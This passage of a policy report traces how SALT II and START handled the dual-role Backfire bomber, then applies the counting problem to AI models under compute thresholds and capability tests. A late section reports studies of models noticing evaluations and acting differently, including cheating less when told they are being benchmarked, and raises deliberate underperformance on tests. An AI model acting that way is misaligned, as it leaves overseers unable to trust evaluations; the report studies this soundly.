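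The administration found evidence that the Soviet Union was producing Backfires at a constant rate slightly above 30 a year, but admitted that the data were ambiguous. Its main charge was that the Soviet air force's temporary deployment of Backfires to Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984 was inconsistent with the promise not to increase the bomber's radius in a way that would let it strike American territory.

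Moving a bomber north brings it closer to America but does not increase its radius. The White House was therefore treating the radius clause as if it banned forward basing, a ban Vance had failed to get in 1978. The Soviet navy had also been flying Backfires with the same reach from the same bases since 1975, four years before the statement.

The administration had some grounds for concern. The Soviet Union had also said it did not intend to give the bomber intercontinental reach "in any other manner", and air force crews who practiced at northern bases would have been better prepared to attack America. This was a good reason to watch the bases, but it was weak evidence that the Soviets had broken their promise. The finding also relied explicitly on the American estimate of the bomber's radius, which the Soviets had never accepted and American agencies were about to revise.

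American representatives raised both complaints at the Standing Consultative Commission that spring. The Soviets called the worry about Arctic bases "totally groundless". They gave the Backfire's radius as 2,200 kilometers, the figure they had dropped from their statement in 1978, and said it carried no cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers. They also said, "under instruction", that production did not exceed 30 a year, a more formal confirmation than Brezhnev's remark in Vienna.

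According to the American summary of their reply, the Soviets argued that the bomber could not reach the "continental US" from anywhere in the Soviet Union. But the 1979 promise had covered all American territory, including Alaska, which the bomber could reach even by the Soviet figure.

### The intelligence agencies agree

By September 1985 the agencies had settled the argument that had divided them since 1976. According to the CIA paper, recent analysis had led all of them to consider the Backfire an intermediate-range bomber.

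They also agreed that it had a limited ability to attack the United States. On a one-way flight at high altitude, it could cover all or almost all of the country if it started from an Arctic base or refueled once in the air. If it had to return, it could cover only about half the country, even with an Arctic base and refueling. This was close to the CIA's view in 1976. The military agencies accepted the shorter range in 1985, six years after the summit and too late to affect the Senate's debate.

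Officials then had to decide whether to raise the Backfire at the commission's autumn session. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American commissioner recommended against it. So did the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had spent years trying to get the Backfire counted. Production no longer seemed to exceed 30 a year, and the Arctic deployments had not recurred. The Soviets may have stopped them because of the American complaint, but only a few months had passed. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to keep pressing the issue, arguing that the bomber could strike the United States and that some of the new intelligence strengthened the case.

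The public heard less about the change. In 1986 *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's annual report on Soviet forces, still grouped the Backfire with the Bear H and the Blackjack as "intercontinental-capable" bombers. That label was defensible if one-way flights counted, but readers could not tell from the report that every intelligence agency now put the aircraft in a lower class. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* also lists the bomber's intercontinental capability and its production rate as separate SALT II issues.

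The critics' list in the Congressional Record also included the charge that the Soviet Union had put long-range missiles on its Backfires. If true, this would have been more serious than building 31 aircraft in a year, because the treaty itself would have counted any Backfire equipped for long-range cruise missiles. But the British minister told Parliament in 1986 that there was no evidence of such missiles on the bomber.

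The United States never resolved its complaints about the Backfire. On 27 May 1986, Reagan decided to stop observing SALT II. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which he signed the following February, attributes the decision to Soviet violations in general, particularly a prohibited new missile and the encryption of missile test signals, and does not mention the bomber. The United States exceeded the treaty's limits on 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber with cruise missiles. The administration then dropped SALT II issues from the main findings of its compliance reports. Carter had called the Backfire commitments essential to the treaty, but they played no visible part in ending it.

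### START I and New START

SALT II had defined heavy bombers mainly by listing them. The two countries signed the next strategic arms treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991. It counted a bomber as heavy if its type had a range of more than 8,000 kilometers or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

The threshold of 8,000 kilometers, about 4,320 nautical miles, fell between the rival estimates of 1976. The Backfire would have counted as strategic on the Air Force's figure of 5,400 miles, but not on the CIA's highest figure of 4,150. By 1991 the American agencies had stopped arguing, and the bomber's actual range of about 3,700 miles was 14 percent below the threshold.

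The treaty did not count the Backfire toward its limits, but the Soviet Union made a separate declaration about the aircraft. It promised not to give the Backfire intercontinental capability by any means, including refueling, and to keep no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The treaty also did not count nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, the other gray-area weapon of the 1970s, and each side made declarations about those too.

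Soviet leaders had rejected a separate limit of 275 Backfires in 1975. They accepted an overall ceiling of 500 in 1991 because it did not label the aircraft strategic or require them to give anything up. About 370 Backfires were in service when the Soviet Union broke up, and the factory built slightly fewer than 500 in all.

START I expired in December 2009, and the declaration lapsed with it. New START, which took effect in February 2011, kept the 8,000-kilometer threshold and named only the Tu-95MS (a later version of the Bear) and the Tu-160 (the Blackjack) as Russia's existing heavy bombers. It left out the Backfire, this time without a declaration.

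Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. This would have been another pledge in place of a treaty, but Washington had not formally accepted it when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had no successor treaty ready, so the limit on their heavy bombers ended, as the limit on the Backfire had in 2009.

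### The aircraft since the Cold War

Ukraine inherited about 60 Backfires from the Soviet Union and had scrapped nearly all of them by 2006 under an American-funded disarmament program. The program removed more of the bombers than any SALT or START promise did. In 2011 Russia transferred its naval Backfires to the air force, ending the division between the services that had lasted since 1974.

Soviet and Russian forces have used the Backfire only in regional wars, and only with conventional weapons. Soviet crews bombed Afghanistan from December 1987, and Russian crews later flew missions in Chechnya, Georgia and Syria. In April 2022, Backfires bombed besieged Mariupol, and they have since fired about 300 Kh-22 missiles (NATO's AS-4) at Ukraine. This record fits the State Department's description of a medium bomber for use around the edges of the Soviet Union, but it cannot show what the Soviet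 General Staff planned for a nuclear war.

The war in Ukraine has also shown that a bomber's base is a poor guide to its target. Russia has kept Backfires at Olenya, an Arctic airfield on the Kola Peninsula. In the 1980s, American analysts would have seen air force Backfires there as a possible threat to New York. The base is about 1,800 kilometers from Ukraine, which now gives the bombers some protection from drones, though Ukraine says it has damaged two Backfires there.

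On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four Backfires at Belaya, an air base near Irkutsk in Siberia, and damaged at least one more. The Space Review puts the total destroyed in the war at about ten and the remaining fleet at probably fewer than 60. Many of those may be unfit to fly, since Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in 2023 that only 27 were in working order. Russia cannot easily replace its losses, because production ended in 1993.

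Russia has been modernizing some of its old Backfires instead of building new ones. The upgraded version, the Tu-22M3M, first flew in December 2018 and has newer electronics and engines from the Tu-160. Russia planned to convert up to 30 aircraft. The conversion reportedly also restores in-flight refueling equipment. If Team B's estimate of the range added by one refueling is right, a bomber from a base near Murmansk could then reach any large city in the continental United States on a one-way flight. The 1991 declaration would have prohibited this, but no Russian commitment about the aircraft has been in force since START I expired.

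## Why dual-role systems are hard to count by category

SALT II limited weapons by category. An object inside a category normally added one to the aggregate, and an object outside it added nothing. Such a count works well when four conditions hold:

- Outsiders can observe whether an object belongs.
- Membership stays fixed for the life of the agreement.
- Membership tracks the danger that the parties want to limit.
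- Both sides' borderline systems get the same treatment.

A missile silo comes close to meeting all four conditions. Satellites can find it, and it cannot move. Under the treaty text published by The American Presidency Project, neither side could build new fixed ICBM launchers or relocate old ones. The missile inside can reach the other superpower even if it is currently aimed elsewhere, and both countries had similar silos.

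The Backfire was much harder to count by category. Photo interpreters could recognize one and count the whole force to within a few aircraft, but they could not see its range, which was supposed to make it strategic. American estimates of that range in 1976 differed by at least 1,250 nautical miles. The Heritage Foundation considered even the usual definition of a heavy bomber, based on unrefueled range, "somewhat deceptive" because range depends on payload and other factors.

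The bomber's reach could also change without a redesign while the treaty was in force. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, argued that the Backfire needed only tanker support and adequate training for a strategic role, and that neither was difficult to acquire. Perry, an analyst at the American defense research institute RAND, added that conversion kits could quickly turn almost any large aircraft, civil or military, into a tanker. The number of Soviet tankers in one year was therefore a poor guide to the number in the next.

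Neither counting the Backfire nor excluding it would have reflected the danger it posed. A Backfire assigned to hunt carriers in the Norwegian Sea would have used up as much of the aggregate limit as an ICBM with ten warheads if the bomber counted, while excluding it would have left out even a Backfire on a one-way flight to Chicago. Any rule that included the bomber because of its reach would also have included the American fighter-bombers in Europe, which Washington refused to count.

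### One of a type counts for all

The drafters of SALT II knew that some weapons would look like counted ones but do a different job, so they wrote several rules for them. The simplest rule treated every weapon of a type alike. In the agreed statements published by the National Academies, every bomber of a listed type is a heavy bomber. If a single launcher had contained or launched an ICBM, all launchers of that type counted as ICBM launchers. All the ICBM launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, counted toward the limits on MIRVs, whatever missile each one held.

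Under this rule, the observer doesn't have to examine each object, but harmless ones count against the owner's limit. A mothballed B-52 counted as much toward the American total as one on alert. The owner can accept this if it knows the rule in advance and avoids mixing dangerous and harmless versions of the same type.

Under the type rule, negotiators had to count either every Backfire or none, which in the summer of 1979 meant 131 aircraft or zero. The rule applies only once a type is on the list, so negotiators still have to decide whether the type belongs there.

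The treaty could still have counted the whole Backfire force in another way. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, reports that in February 1979 American officials revealed Soviet tests of an air-launched cruise missile from a Backfire. The missile's range in the tests was about 750 miles (1,200 kilometers), twice the treaty's 600-kilometer threshold. If the Soviet Union had armed one squadron of Backfires with the missile, all the others would have counted too, unless they had visible differences showing that they could not carry it.

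### Visible differences: the tankers and the submarine hunter

The treaty used the term "functionally related observable differences" for features that indicated whether an airplane could perform a counted mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, and the owner could help by taking cooperative measures.

The word "functionally" meant that the difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, such as the lack of a bomb bay, which would keep it from dropping bombs. A painted stripe would let interpreters tell two bombers apart, but the striped one could still drop bombs.

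The treaty accepted less proof for some aircraft. A B-52 or a Bear counted toward the aggregate either way, and the only question was whether it also counted toward the ceiling of 1,320 as a carrier of long-range cruise missiles. Any externally observable difference could settle that. The drafters presumably asked for less proof because a mistake would do less harm, since the aircraft would still count toward the aggregate.

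The 31 Soviet tankers were the easiest case. They were Myasishchev bombers, which the West called Bisons, so the type rule would have counted them. The Soviet Union promised to give all 31 functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, though the treaty never entered into force. The aircraft could have lost their bomb bays and still worked as tankers, because a crew does not need a bomb bay to refuel another aircraft.

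This solved the problem of the tankers but not of the Backfire, because a Bison tanker that could no longer bomb New York could still refuel a Backfire on its way there.

The Tu-142 was harder to classify. The Tupolev bureau developed it from the Tu-95 Bear, which was on the treaty's list, and gave it a larger wing, a longer fuselage, and equipment for finding and attacking submarines. Photo interpreters could tell the two aircraft apart. But the Tu-142 had a very long range and carried torpedoes, and its longer fuselage did not rule out its carrying nuclear bombs.

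The negotiators agreed that Tu-142 aircraft "in their current configuration" were a different type from the Bear, and exempted these aircraft by name from the rule on functionally related differences. The Soviet Union could go on improving them for use against submarines. The two sides also agreed that the exemption set no precedent, which suggests they saw how many other aircraft might qualify on the same reasoning.

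Judged by range alone, the Tu-142 was more clearly strategic than the Backfire. The United States did not insist on counting it as strategic because of its equipment and mission, and accepted the risk that the Soviet Union might rearm it later. That risk was plausible, since Tupolev's designers planned a missile-carrying version, though the Soviet Union never built it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Soviet Union resumed production of the old Bear bomber to carry a new cruise missile, the AS-15. The missile entered service at least four years earlier than if the Soviets had waited for the Blackjack. The new Bear was easy to classify because the type was already on the list. A Tu-142 with the same missile would have lost its exemption, but American analysts would have had to notice the change first.

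### Drones, cruise missiles and the SS-20

A cruise missile and a reconnaissance drone can be nearly the same machine, differing mainly in whether it carries a warhead or a camera. SALT II used several overlapping rules to distinguish them. If either side had tested or deployed a type of unmanned, guided, winged vehicle to deliver weapons, the treaty counted every vehicle of that type as a weapon. Unarmed vehicles were exempt if externally observable design features distinguished them from armed ones. Neither side could convert drones into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers, or convert such missiles into drones. Each side also declared that it had no plans to put unarmed drones of that range on aircraft, except for target drones, and promised ample notice if its plans changed.

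The drafters had reason to take many precautions. *Cruise Missiles*, a 1977 Scientific American article, called telling strategic from tactical versions difficult but not impossible. Perry, however, thought no feasible inspection could credibly establish a cruise missile's range. He cited a magazine's account of how adding 15 or 20 centimeters of fuselage for fuel could extend a missile's range from 650 miles to 1,300 nautical miles.

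The American sea-launched missile that Huisken describes was a little over six meters long, so detecting a 20-centimeter change would have meant noticing a difference of only about 3 percent. Under SALT II, an ICBM became a new type only if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, its payload) changed by more than 5 percent, or if its stages or propellant changed. Under a similar 5 percent rule for length, a 20-centimeter change that doubled a cruise missile's range would not have made it a new type.

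The treaty relied on tests to classify cruise missiles. If one had flown more than 600 kilometers, every missile of its type counted as capable of flying that far. A government could still try to hide a missile's range by never testing it at full distance, but it would then have to rely on a weapon it had not fully tested.

The drafters found a different solution for a ballistic missile with a similar problem. The SS-20, a mobile missile for use against Europe and Asia, was a scaled-down version of an ICBM, the SS-16. American officials worried that the Soviet Union could quickly convert the SS-20 into an SS-16, and Perry agreed that a two-stage missile could rather easily become a three-stage ICBM. The treaty left the SS-20 out of the count but banned the parts that would have turned it into an ICBM. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its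 third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle.

A hidden stock of third stages would have defeated this rule, and satellites could not see inside every factory. But under the rule, finding such a stock would at least have proved a violation.

### One airframe for both missions

The rules for tankers, drones and the SS-20 all relied on a part that was needed for only one of the two missions. The Backfire had no such part. It used the same engines, wings, fuel tanks and weapons bay whether its target was Hamburg, an aircraft carrier or Chicago.

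Removing the weapons bay would have made the aircraft useless as a bomber anywhere. Removing the refueling probe, as the Soviet Union apparently did later, would not have prevented a one-way flight from the Arctic. Special markings on the naval aircraft could have shown which service owned them, but not where they could fly.

A smaller fuel load would have put American cities out of the Backfire's reach, but crews attacking Europe needed the fuel too, because they would fly low to avoid radar and then return home. If a low-level attack cut the combat radius by almost 30 percent, as in the table that Heritage reprinted, a Backfire with a range of 3,700 nautical miles could have flown about 2,400 kilometers to a defended target, roughly the distance from Poltava to London, and returned. That round trip therefore needed roughly as much fuel as a one-way flight from Murmansk to New York.

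The problem was worse for bombers based at Anadyr. The Soviet Union would have had to cut the Backfire's range by more than 40 percent to keep them from reaching Seattle. On the same calculation, the plane's radius against defended targets would have shrunk to about 1,400 kilometers, too short to bomb Berlin from Poltava and return. No Soviet government would have agreed to such a cut, and American satellites could not have confirmed it anyway, because the fuel tanks were inside the airframe.

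### Limiting missions instead of numbers

If a weapon has too many missions to fit a category, negotiators might try to limit the missions instead. In *The future of arms control. Part II, Arms control and technological change*, a short monograph for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Bertram (1978) proposed that governments agree on military missions that neither side should seek. Westbrook (1987) explained the reasoning behind this proposal in *Arms Control*.

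Westbrook, a US Air Force major, first argues that technology undermines numerical limits. If a country limited to ten launchers learns to put three warheads on each missile, it keeps to the limit but triples the threat. Ceilings can also encourage building, because governments come to feel obliged to build up to the permitted number.

Bertram's alternative focuses on what armed forces could do, such as launch a surprise attack or a disarming first strike, rather than on what they have, such as missiles and tanks. An agreement not to prepare for a first strike would still apply after someone invented a new warhead. Westbrook names three capabilities that could be limited: destroying submarines, land-based missiles, and satellites. He also argues that earlier agreements had pursued the same end indirectly. He reads the two sides' 1974 limit on missiles with MIRVs as an attempt to make a first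 strike harder.

The proposal suited the gray-area weapons that Croker thought difficult to fit into SALT. Negotiators could have asked the Soviet Union not to prepare the Backfire for attacks on America, by keeping it away from Arctic bases and tankers and not training crews for such flights, without having to decide how to classify it. Vance asked for much of this in 1977 and 1978. The Soviet statement that Brezhnev handed over in 1979, with its clauses on intercontinental capability and refueling, was partly the kind of mission limit Bertram had in mind.

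The ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against ballistic missiles, came closer to successfully limiting a mission. It covered conventional interceptors, launchers and radars, and the two governments also agreed to discuss limits on any future system that could replace them using other physical principles. Perry notes that experts on both sides thought a conventional missile defense system would be impossible to conceal. A limit on a mission is much easier to check when the mission requires large, specialized equipment.

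The Backfire needed very little that was specific to its second mission. Westbrook admits that banning a mission does not remove the weapons that could perform it. For example, an agreement against surprise attack in Europe would leave the tanks in place. Governments may also understand the same mission differently. Westbrook, citing Bertram's own paper, observes that American ideas such as "crisis stability" were not part of Soviet doctrine.

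Verification was a more serious obstacle. Perry thought outsiders could verify the Backfire's role even less credibly than a cruise missile's range, and the guarantees that Vance sought in March 1977 seemed to him "nearly valueless". He did not regard the bomber as a great danger and thought it unlikely to become a major strategic threat soon, but he objected that a promise about its role rested on trust, which the two governments lacked.

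He also explained that weak evidence is so damaging because small signs of a violation, spread over a long period, are hard to interpret, and a democracy may be unable to respond to them. The Arctic deployments of 1983 and 1984 support his point, since the United States could not prove their purpose.

Perry suggested letting reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over the other side's territory. Such flights would have made it much harder to hide new tankers or refueling practice, but they could not have ruled out a one-way attack, which required neither.

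His verdict on the assurances was too sweeping in one respect, because he wrote before the Soviets offered their promise about production, which satellites could check. But that promise limited numbers, and he was largely right about the clauses on missions. Governments have continued to prefer limits they can count. In a commentary on German arms control policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) remarked that "reducing numbers seems easier than controlling strategy."

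### Who pays for a mistake

Since no test could establish how the Soviet Union would use the Backfire, any rule might turn out to be wrong, but negotiators could choose which side a mistake would hurt. The Soviet Union would give up other weapons unnecessarily if they counted a bomber meant only for use in Europe and at sea, and the United States would suffer if they left out a bomber that later attacked America.

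The table applies each remedy to the 131 Backfires of 1979.

| Remedy | If the Backfire was only a theater weapon | If the Soviet Union would have used it against America |
|---|---|---|
| Include all | The Soviet Union gives up 131 other weapons needlessly | The count is right |
| Exclude all | The count is right | The United States faces 131 uncounted bombers |
| Weight of three-fourths | The Soviet Union gives up 98 other weapons needlessly | The United States faces the equivalent of 33 uncounted bombers |
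| Separate ceiling | The Soviet Union loses only the theater bombers it would have built above the ceiling | The United States faces uncounted bombers up to the ceiling |
| Visible modification | The Soviet Union loses much of the bomber's value in Europe | The United States is safe only if the change is hard to reverse |
| Assurance | The Soviet Union loses little | The United States faces the bombers if the promise fails, but can leave the treaty |

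A good argument for counting every doubtful aircraft as strategic is that it gives the owner a reason to remove the doubt. The Soviet General Staff knew its own plans, and Soviet designers could have built a theater bomber that looked different from an intercontinental one. But an owner can also refuse to sign, and the Soviet Union refused every version of this rule for four years.

Weighting is a compromise between counting a dual-role system fully and not counting it at all, and SALT II used it for one kind of weapon. A bomber equipped for long-range ballistic missiles counted as the number of missiles it could carry on one mission. That weight depended on the aircraft's equipment, but a weight for the Backfire had to reflect how likely the Soviet Union was to use it against America, which nobody could measure. If the naval half of the force had kept to missions at sea, even a weight of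 one-half would have been too high.

A separate ceiling limits the damage from wrongly counting a dual-role bomber as strategic or wrongly leaving it out. The owner doesn't have to give up other weapons to make room for the bomber, and the other side knows how many it might face, at most, outside the strategic total. The European allies would also have gained, because a ceiling on Backfires would have applied whether their targets were in America or Germany.

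Relying on an assurance is riskier when the force it covers is larger. In 1979 the 131 Backfires equaled about 5 percent of the 2,504 weapons the Soviet Union declared under the treaty. At the promised production rate, that figure would have risen to about 13 percent by the end of 1985. Without a limit on production, the United States could not have known how far it might rise.

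## General-purpose AI models and which of them would count

No agreement limits how many strategic AI models the United States and China can each have, but the drafters of one would face a version of the Backfire problem. A general-purpose AI model can write software for a bank, search a power company's network for weaknesses, or sort intelligence reports for an air force. It does all of this using the same parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Like the Backfire's airframe, these parameters have no separate military part that the owner could remove or a rival could look for.

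The parallels between AI models and the Backfire are this report's own, and none of the regulators, judges and researchers cited below make the comparison.

Every model that is good at hacking would be strategic under both the Soviet and American definitions of 1969, because anyone with a network connection can use one against a computer in a rival's homeland, even from another continent. The drafters would therefore need another criterion, such as the amount of computation that went into a model, its measured abilities, its mission, or a list of names. Governments and companies already use versions of each criterion for other purposes.

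### Lines drawn by training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest of these to write into a law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose.

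The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Training compute | Law | What crossing the line triggers |
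|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU AI Act | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent; large developers must also publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks |
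| 10²⁶ | New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, from large developers |

These laws define which models count, but none limits how many a developer may train. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has more paperwork but does not have to give anything up. Developers would have much more reason to dispute a threshold, or to train models that stop just short of it, if crossing it used up part of a national quota, as each counted Backfire would have done.

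Under the American laws, coverage also depends on who owns the model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York first defined large developers by their spending on computation, then adopted California's revenue test in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test spares small companies, but it would not work between rival states, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its model could be as dangerous as any company's.

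The European line is more flexible, because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a copy of the law with its explanatory text, lists factors the Commission should weigh, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A procedure like this would have suited the Backfire, because someone could have considered its range, tankers and crew training together. But it needs a judge whom both sides accept, and the superpowers had only a joint commission in which neither could overrule the other.

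The United States briefly had a national definition too. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly trained model with dangerous abilities, or one that "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This was similar to the Joint Chiefs' view of the Backfire, which was based on what the bomber could do, including after an upgrade, regardless of any restraint in its use. Until officials worked out better criteria, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

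### What a compute line misses

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the number of operations.
- N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text.
- D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training run.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

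Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's main threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts it over the threshold, though it may be only slightly better. Any numerical threshold will separate some similar models in this way. Distillation, later training and run-time computation cause larger errors.

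In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it many of the same abilities. Training a distilled model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6 percent of the EU's main compute threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the original model's compute also matters, so a distilled version still counts as general-purpose if the original did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

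New York's original law also covered some distilled models, if they had cost more than $5 million in computation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law on which models it covers, and California's definition has no clause on distilled models. Such a clause would be hard to enforce between rivals, because a developer can distill a competitor's model by sending it millions of questions and has no reason to admit it.

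Later training can also change what a model does. SB 53 deals with this by adding the compute used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original total. That closes one loophole, but a little extra training may improve a dangerous skill greatly while barely changing the total. The Backfire C's new engines raised a similar difficulty.

The thresholds don't count run-time computation. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes about 2 × 10¹⁷. Fifty million such answers would use 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold for training. The amount of reasoning can also greatly affect a model's performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an OpenAI model scored 38.6 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the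 maximum. The maximum setting also cost about 46 percent less overall, because the model solved the puzzles in fewer steps. Adding up run-time computation would therefore not reliably measure ability either.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated faster than a range limit. START I's threshold of 8,000 kilometers still made sense in New START twenty years later because the distances between continents had not changed. The EU meant its threshold to cover the most advanced models of the moment, and the European Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the set of models with systemic risk might change. As developers find better training methods, they can get more ability from the same number of operations. The Commission is already reviewing the threshold.

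### Measured capability

The alternative is to test what a model can do and count it if it passes a set threshold. Some developers already classify their own models this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes two levels of chemical and biological danger. At the first, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the second, it could replace rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed the model at the first level, "with some uncertainty". These levels are closer to what a rival would fear than any count of operations is, but Anthropic chose the tests and judged the results itself.

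Even an agreed test can give very different results under different conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into puzzle environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100 percent score on the adapted setup.

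In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can reuse earlier work. The model's parameters are the same in both setups, just as the Backfire was the same airplane whether it flew high all the way or flew low near the target. If a treaty counted every model that scored above 85 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra would count with only one of the two setups.

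ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a military skill, so a treaty would need tests of hacking, weapons design or similar skills. The results would still depend on the test conditions. Negotiators could agree on a standard setup, as the SALT II drafters did when they defined a cruise missile's range in its standard design mode. But the owner could use the model with better tools than the standard allowed, and a rival would worry most about what the model could do at its best.

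A treaty limit would also change the owner's incentives. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier model, gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 percent from the adapted setup. The standard setup gave 62.7 percent. A company selling a model wants the highest defensible score, but under the limit its government would prefer the lowest. The Soviet Union had the same incentive to report a low figure when it gave the Backfire a combat radius of 2,200 kilometers.

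### Results that change when a model detects a test

An airplane's fuel tanks stay the same size whether or not a satellite is overhead, but some AI models can detect signs that they are being tested and act differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of the runs in one test, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

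A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test was connected with a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company did not estimate how much behavior changed or in which direction.

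A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

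A model can also look less safe in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

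These studies are mostly about how models behave, but a treaty's limits would depend more on what models can do. None of the studies shows a model hiding an ability in order to stay below a limit. But they weaken the assumption that a test result will hold outside the test, and an owner who wanted a low score could train a model to perform badly when it detected that it was being tested.

Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas American satellites photographed the Kazan factory without Moscow's consent. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time that Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. If a friendly government can lose access in this way, a rival would need a treaty right to it.

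Access to a released version would not be enough to decide whether a model counts. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers the more permissive Mythos only to people and organizations it has vetted. Under SALT II's rule on functionally related observable differences, the safeguards would count as functional because they stop some uses, but not as observable because satellites cannot detect them. The developer can also switch them off without retraining the model, so a drafter who exempted Fable would be relying on Anthropic's word.

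### Military use and developers' limits

The State Department preferred to judge the Backfire by its mission, and that test could now apply to AI models, which have been used in war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

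Claude's role in that strike, if any, is unknown. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

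A mission test would not clearly settle whether Claude counts as strategic. Most of its users are civilians, so its main purpose is civilian. Its reported military use was in a regional war, which negotiators in the 1970s would have called a theater mission. By that reasoning Claude, like the Backfire, would stay outside a strategic limit, even though the same model could help choose targets in China or Russia. And if the developer could not tell what its model had done in a particular strike, a foreign government would be very unlikely to find out.

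Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, cutting it off from military contracts.

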